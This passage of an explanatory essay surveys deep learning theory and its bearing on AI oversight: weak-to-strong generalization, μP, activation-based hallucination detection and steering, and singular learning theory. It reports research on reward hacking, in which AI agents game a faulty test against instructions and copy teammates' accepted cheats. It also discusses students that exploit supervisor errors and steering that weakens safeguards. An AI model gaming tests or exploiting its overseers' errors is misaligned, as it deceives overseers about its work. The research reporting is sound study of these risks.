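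The general advice has held up better than the formulas. Burns and colleagues also needed early stopping to keep their large models from imitating the supervisor's errors. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) gives error bounds for classification and tests them on language models. It also concludes that the supervisor must be good and that the student must not train on the supervisor's labels for too long. But no one has shown that a language model's error falls as the square of its supervisor's.

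Early stopping is also difficult in practice. In their simulations, Medvedev and colleagues picked the best stopping time by comparing the student with the truth, but people can't make that comparison when they supervise a model on work they can't judge.

### Errors that a student can exploit

In the theorem, early stopping helps because the teacher's mistakes are mostly in low-variance directions, which the student learns last. Human raters also make systematic mistakes, such as preferring answers that flatter them. If an error of this kind were in a direction of variance 1, the student would have copied 99.3 percent of it by the time it learned the truth, and early stopping would not help.

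Some theorists have studied systematic errors. In the framework of *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025), training on biased weak labels doesn't converge to the right answer even with unlimited data. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) covers teachers that rely on clues that accompany the right answer only in their training data. Its theorems separate the error caused by these clues from the error caused by noisy labels. Results like these apply to a teacher that makes systematic errors, but not to a student that looks for the teacher's mistakes and exploits them.

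Burns and colleagues warned that future models will probably represent human behavior very well, and so might learn to predict what a supervisor would say instead of what is true. The student models in their own experiments may have represented the errors of their small supervisor models poorly, which would have made imitation less likely. A random feature model has no representation of its teacher. It fits labels, and the mathematics does not distinguish an honest student from one that behaves well only where the teacher can check.

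Reinforcement learning makes this worse. In the theorem, inputs come from a fixed distribution, and the student cannot influence which ones the teacher labels. In reinforcement learning, the model produces the outputs that the supervisor scores, and training pushes it toward whatever scores highest. If the supervisor overrates one answer in 10,000, a student that samples at random will rarely produce that answer, but one that searches for high scores may well find it. None of these follow-ups proves anything about a student that searches this way.

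### Agents that copy each other's cheating

A recent experiment on agents shows how far real systems can depart from the theorem's setting. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave AI agents programming problems that included one faulty test. Correct code failed this test, and an agent could pass it only by cheating, which the instructions forbade. When agents running one of the models worked alone, 7 percent cheated. Vaid then put agents running the same model in teams with a shared record of their submissions. Among those that could see a teammate's cheat marked "accepted", 94 percent cheated, compared with 4 percent of those that saw only honest work.

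Rejecting the cheat did not reliably stop later agents from cheating. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that saw them in the record still cheated. Results also varied by model. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. The experiments were limited because Vaid planted the first cheat in most of them, and every task was a programming problem with a single bad test.

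None of the weak-to-strong theorems addresses this result. They describe how a teacher's labels change a student's weights, but Vaid's agents kept the same weights and differed only in the text they were given. The relevant theory would be one of in-context learning, a language model's ability to pick up a method from examples in its input. Theorists have begun to study how this ability forms in simplified models, but they would also have to explain why the wording around an example matters so much. When Vaid added one line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance, the share of agents that copied the same cheat fell from 96 to 68 percent.

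### What already carries over

A theory can be useful without covering a whole system. Simon and colleagues cite evidence that fine-tuning a language model changes it in a nearly linear way. If so, linear models may describe fine-tuning better than they describe pretraining. The limit on students still doesn't apply to fine-tuning, however, because fine-tuning starts from the pretrained model and not from zero.

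The best example of a theory that carries over concerns the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights. Under the standard setup, the best learning rate falls as a network gets wider, so a value tuned on a small model is wrong for a large one. Tuning at full size would mean repeating a very expensive training run. Greg Yang and Edward Hu studied what happens as the width goes to infinity. A neuron adds up signals from every neuron in the layer below. At the start, these signals are random and largely cancel out, but a training step shifts them in a coordinated way, so a wider layer amplifies its effect. Yang and Hu wrote the learning rate as

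η = η₀ × width^c

and worked out which exponents c keep training stable while the features still change. With c = −1, for example, a layer that grows from 500 to 16,000 neurons needs a learning rate 32 times smaller, and η₀ stays the same. They called the full set of rules the maximal update parameterization, or μP. Developers can use it to tune η₀ on a narrow, cheap model and reuse the value on a wide one. In tests on transformers of different widths, the best value hardly moved.

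μP did not come from the collaboration. One of its main ideas, shrinking the network's output so that the features have to change, first appeared in work on two-layer networks by Montanari and others, before the grant began. This is a strong reply to the critique, since an idea from a toy model now helps developers train large transformers. The theory doesn't fully explain its own success, though. It describes infinitely wide networks, and researchers are still working out why the best settings stabilize at the much smaller widths that people use.

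Scaling laws are power laws, so their predictions depend heavily on the exponent. Ten times the computing power cuts the error by 11 percent if the exponent is 0.05 and by 21 percent if it is 0.1. No theory can yet reliably predict the exponents of realistic models, so developers measure them on smaller models and extrapolate. In the linear weak-to-strong model, by contrast, the theorem gives an exponent of 2, and the exponent in simulations was 2.03.

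Both μP and scaling laws concern quantities that developers can measure at full scale. If a learning rate transfers badly, developers will see it in the training loss and can correct the setting. A prediction that a student will overcome its supervisor's errors is much harder to check on a frontier model, because it matters most on tasks for which nobody has the correct labels.

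## How does this work relate to interpretability and singular learning theory?

When nobody can check a model's answers, looking inside the model may help. A language model processes text in layers, each of which produces long lists of numbers called activations. Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain a trained network's behavior by studying its features, which are the patterns it responds to, and its circuits, which are groups of components that compute with those features. Mikhail Belkin's group first proposed a theory of how networks learn features, then turned it into a tool for finding concepts inside language models.

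### From a theory of features to a tool

One way to find out what matters to a predictor f is to change its input slightly and see how much the output moves. The gradient ∇f(x) lists how fast the output changes with each coordinate of x. The average gradient outer product (AGOP) combines the gradients at all n training inputs into one matrix:

AGOP = (1/n) × Σ ∇f(xᵢ)∇f(xᵢ)ᵀ

The top eigenvectors of the average gradient outer product are the directions in which small changes to the input change the output most. A plain average of the gradients could miss them. If f(x) = x₁² and x₁ is spread evenly around zero, the gradients cancel out even though the output depends only on x₁. The outer product squares the gradients, so they can't cancel.

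In *Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines*, Radhakrishnan, Beaglehole and colleagues (2022) proposed that neural networks learn features this way. They conjectured that, for a layer with weights W, WᵀW is proportional to the AGOP taken with respect to the layer's input, which would mean the layer amplifies whatever most affects the output. They proved this for some special ways of training one layer at a time. In ordinary networks trained on 121 classification tasks, the median correlation between the two matrices was above 0.85.

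In *On the Neural Feature Ansatz for Deep Neural Networks*, Tansley, Massart and Cartis (2025) proved a version of the conjecture for deep linear networks but also found nonlinear networks that violate it while fitting their training data arbitrarily closely. *The Features at Convergence Theorem* (2025) offers an alternative, derived from first principles, for networks trained with a penalty on large weights.

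Even so, the AGOP can expose a model that is right for the wrong reasons. Radhakrishnan and colleagues trained a network to recognize lipstick in photographs of faces with 91 percent accuracy. The AGOP showed that the network relied mostly on the eyes. Giving every face the same lips lowered accuracy by less than 4 points, while replacing the eyes lowered it by 27.

Kernel methods normally can't learn features, because their measure of similarity between inputs is fixed. The group's recursive feature machine (RFM) lets the measure adapt:

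1. Fit a kernel predictor to the training data.
2. Compute the predictor's AGOP, and call it M.
3. Redefine the squared distance between inputs x and z as (x − z)ᵀM(x − z), so that differences in influential directions count for more.
4. Fit the predictor again with the new distances, and repeat.

Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregate and conquer*, applied this to the activations of language models. Their acknowledgements list the collaboration's grants from both funders, so this is a more direct link to AI oversight than the weak-to-strong theorem. They labeled prompts by whether each contains a concept, such as a hallucination (a made-up statement), then ran an RFM on the activations at each layer and kept the top eigenvectors as the concept's directions. To check a new text, the detector measures how far the text's activations point along these directions at each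 layer, and a final predictor combines the measurements.

The same directions can steer the model. While it writes, the researchers change the activations at each layer:

new activation = old activation + ε × c

Here c is the concept's top direction at that layer, and ε sets how strongly to push.

### How much of the gain comes from the theory?

Beaglehole and colleagues tested their detectors on Llama-3.1-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters. HaluEval and FAVA are tests of hallucination detection. The F1 score runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when a detector finds more hallucinations and raises fewer false alarms.

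| Detector | HaluEval accuracy | FAVA F1 |
|---|---|---|
| RFM on activations | 93.8% | .652 |
| Linear regression on activations | 92.9% | .620 |
| Logistic regression on activations | 93.5% | .355 |
| Llama itself, prompted | 60.0% | .000 |
| GPT-4o, prompted | 65.2% | .660 |

On HaluEval, nearly all of the gain comes from reading activations, and very little from using RFM to read them. Logistic regression, a standard statistical method, beats GPT-4o by 28.3 points when applied to activations, and RFM adds another 0.3. Some of that lead may come from the labels, since the detectors learned from about 12,000 labeled examples while GPT-4o had only a prompt.

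On FAVA, RFM scores only slightly higher than linear regression, and the gap is smaller than the variation between random splits of the data. GPT-4o scores slightly higher than both. RFM does nearly double the score of logistic regression, which looks better for the theory. It was also part of the best activation-based detector on every hallucination benchmark in the study, so it does seem to help, usually by a little.

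It made more difference to steering. When the researchers steered models to rewrite Python programs in JavaScript, RFM directions worked best overall, ahead of linear and logistic regression. Principal component analysis, a common way to find directions without fitting labels, never produced a valid translation. In another test, they steered Llama to interpret "Newton" as Cam Newton, the American football player. Llama described his career when they used the RFM direction, but credited Newton with inventing the baseball when they used the one from linear regression.

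The theory doesn't explain why steering works. A direction can distinguish English from Chinese just by detecting the different characters, so it isn't obvious why adding it to the activations should make a model translate. Beaglehole and colleagues call the link between detection and steering a fundamental open question.

In February 2026 the group published a larger study in *Science*. According to UC San Diego's *A New Method to Steer AI Output Uncovers Vulnerabilities and Potential Improvements*, the researchers found and steered 512 concepts in open models, including fears, moods and places. Each concept took fewer than 500 training examples and less than a minute on a single graphics processor. Newer and larger models were easier to steer. Steering can also weaken a model's safeguards.

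The researchers couldn't test closed models such as Claude because outsiders can't access their activations. That limits outside auditors more than developers, who could run such a detector on their own models. A more serious limit for safety is that someone has to name the concept and supply labeled examples. In MIT News' *Exposing biases, moods, personalities, and abstract concepts hidden in large language models*, Radhakrishnan compares the method to fishing with bait for one species, and unsupervised searches, which look for patterns without labels, to fishing with a big net. The targeted method takes less computation, but it can't find a concept that nobody thought to look for. Reliably labeled examples of a concept like deception may also be scarce.

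### What theory and interpretability could give each other

Some interpretability researchers hope for a full explanation of how networks work, while others want fixes for particular problems. The steering tool suits the second group better. Simon and colleagues, one of whom also worked on the steering study, are more interested in a full explanation. They want learning mechanics, their proposed theory of training, to be the physics of deep learning, with mechanistic interpretability as its biology. They already count the AGOP conjecture among the simple empirical laws that such a theory should explain.

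They suggest that theory could first test four assumptions that interpretability researchers often make:

- **Linearity:** each feature corresponds to a direction in the space of activations. Steering with one fixed vector per layer supports this, though Beaglehole and colleagues note that some concepts are exceptions.
- **Locality:** a feature or circuit occupies a particular part of the network. Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, found a complication in Pythia-1B, an open language model. Disabling all eight attention heads in its first layer did far more damage than the eight separate effects added together, so a researcher who disabled one head at a time would underestimate them.
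- **Sparsity:** each feature matters for only a small share of inputs.
- **Compositionality:** simple mechanisms combine into complicated ones. This is close to the collaboration's own hypothesis about depth.

With a theory, researchers could derive from the data and the training process when each assumption holds. This would help auditors know when a method is likely to miss something. If an auditor searches for sparse features and finds no sign of deception, the result means little unless deception would show up as a sparse feature. Theorists would first need a formal definition of a feature, and they have not yet agreed on one.

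Simon and colleagues also want to explain how features form. Interpretability researchers mostly describe finished networks, and a theory of training might explain how those networks develop, as evolution explains the anatomy of animals. In return, interpretability gives theorists specific structures to explain, such as the induction head, a component that finds an earlier occurrence of the current word and helps copy what came next. Theorists have since built simplified models of how induction heads arise. Such targets are useful because these structures would not be expected to form in networks trained on the simple data that most theorems assume.

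Physicists now have a large project of their own in this area, the Simons Collaboration on the Physics of Learning and Neural Computation. The Simons Foundation launched it in 2025, and Surya Ganguli of Stanford directs it. It can receive up to $2 million a year for four years and may be extended for three more. None of its 17 members was among the 11 on the 2020 grant. They plan to treat AI as a complex physical system and ask how data, training and architecture together produce abilities such as reasoning. The collaboration's announced aims don't mention AI safety either. Simon and colleagues think this community is arguably already building learning mechanics.

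### Singular learning theory

Timaeus is an AI safety research organization that began in 2023 with a grant of $142,000, a small fraction of what the two Simons projects could receive. Its work is based on singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed to extend Bayesian statistics to models in which many parameter settings give the same predictions. A Bayesian learner starts with a probability for every setting and raises or lowers it according to how well that setting predicts the data. The resulting probabilities are called the posterior.

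Neural networks have many such redundant settings. If a neuron never activates, changing the weights on its output doesn't change what the network computes. The theory measures this redundancy with the learning coefficient λ (unrelated to the variances written as λ earlier). Around a solution, the volume of settings whose loss is within ε of the minimum shrinks roughly like ε^λ as ε gets smaller. If the data determine all d parameters, λ is d/2. If the output depends only on the sum of two parameters, one can rise while the other falls by the same amount, and λ is 1/2 instead of 1. Halving ε divides the volume by about 2^λ, which is 32 for λ = 5 and about a million billion for λ = 50, so a solution with a low λ takes less precision to specify.

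With n examples, the posterior favors the solution with the lowest value of

n × loss + λ log n

where the logarithm is natural. Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, give the full formula, which has further terms that matter less as n grows.

Suppose that solution A has λ = 5, while solution B has λ = 50 and a loss 0.01 lower. A's simplicity gives it an advantage of 45 × log n, and B's accuracy gives it an advantage of 0.01 × n. With 10,000 examples, these are 414 and 100, so the posterior favors A. With 100,000, they are 518 and 1,000, so it favors B. The advantages are equal at about 48,600 examples, where the posterior switches from A to B quite suddenly. Timaeus calls such switches phase transitions, and hopes that detecting them could help developers keep dangerous capabilities from forming. Timaeus says the strongest criticism of this plan is that nobody knows how common such transitions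 are in real training.

Implicit regularization by gradient descent is a different mechanism. In the linear regression of the benign overfitting theorem, the training loss has the same shape around every perfect fit, so λ is the same for all of them. Gradient descent still converges to the one with the smallest norm because of where it starts and how it updates the weights.

The two ideas are closer in deep networks, where gradient descent tends to drift toward regions where the loss curves gently. Simon and colleagues report that larger steps and smaller batches strengthen this tendency. But λ doesn't depend on the step size, and it doesn't measure curvature. The losses u² and 100u² both have λ = 1/2 at their minimum, though the second curves a hundred times as sharply.

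### Do networks learn like Bayesians?

Developers train networks with stochastic gradient descent, which follows a single path through the possible settings. They do not use Bayesian updating because, as *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials* (2026) points out, the computation would not be feasible. The theory's supporters have acknowledged for years that this is a problem. *Deep Learning is Singular, and That's Good* (2020) lists the relation between gradient descent and the posterior among the important open questions.

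Hoogland, who runs Timaeus, replies that the Bayesian learner is an idealized model, and that researchers should check its predictions on networks trained in the usual way. *Almost Bayesian* (Hennick and De Baerdemacker, 2026) offers some mathematical support for this. It models the late stages of training as diffusion through a porous material. Under reasonable settings, and provided a steady state exists, training settles into a modified version of the posterior that accounts for which regions gradient descent can reach.

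Wang and Murfet call the match between gradient descent and the posterior a hypothesis, and offer an experiment as evidence for it. They trained transformers to classify strings of brackets, using training data that two rules fit perfectly. One rule checks that the brackets nest properly, while the other only checks that there are as many opening as closing brackets, so it wrongly accepts a string like ")(". They estimated how each training example affects the λ of each rule, then reweighted the examples to raise one rule's λ. The share of networks that learned each rule shifted as they had predicted.

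This is a small version of Hoogland's worry about models that behave identically in training but differently in use, and encouragingly, changing the data could decide between them. It is weaker evidence that networks learn like Bayesians, because the most useful examples were strings that almost nest or almost balance, which a person might have picked without any theory.

Hoogland also uses the theory to study distribution shift. The method takes a derivative to estimate how a model's behavior would change if the training distribution changed slightly. Hoogland hopes that adding a few further terms will be enough to handle larger shifts, but this is a guess by analogy with physics.

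*My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* accepts that gradient descent behaves much like Bayesian sampling, but objects that a low λ need not mean a simple function. A polynomial model can be written so that complicated curves leave more parameters free than simple ones do, and the theory would then favor the complicated curves. Daniel Murfet, Timaeus's research director, replied that λ measures how hard a function is to represent in a particular model, not how simple it is in itself. That is a fair defense of the mathematics, but it doesn't explain why λ should favor good predictions in neural networks. *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* adds that the formula is exact only in the limit of infinite data, and can be far off for a large network with finite data.

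The best recent evidence on language models addresses a related question, whether the geometry the theory studies reveals what a network's parts do. Ji and colleagues identified a circuit of 26 components that Pythia-1B uses to match brackets, by disabling parts of the model and watching the effect. They separately estimated λ for each of the model's 144 components. The two methods' rankings of the components agreed fairly well in the finished model, with a correlation of 0.64.

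They also followed the components through 154 snapshots of training. Changes in the curvature of the loss around a component had a median correlation of 0.51 with changes in that component's effect on the output. But the correlation was 0.50 when they used the typical component's effect instead, so most of it reflects a trend across the whole model. A count of tightly constrained directions, which is closer to λ, was more specific to each component, but within the circuit it hardly followed the changes in effect (a correlation of 0.09).

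The study also casts doubt on earlier measurements. Researchers usually estimate λ by sampling weights near the trained ones, but Ji and colleagues found that the standard sampler moves each weight by several times its size, which changes the model's predictions. Even with their more careful method, the agreement in the finished model fell from 0.64 to 0.16 when they replaced the artificial strings with brackets in natural text.
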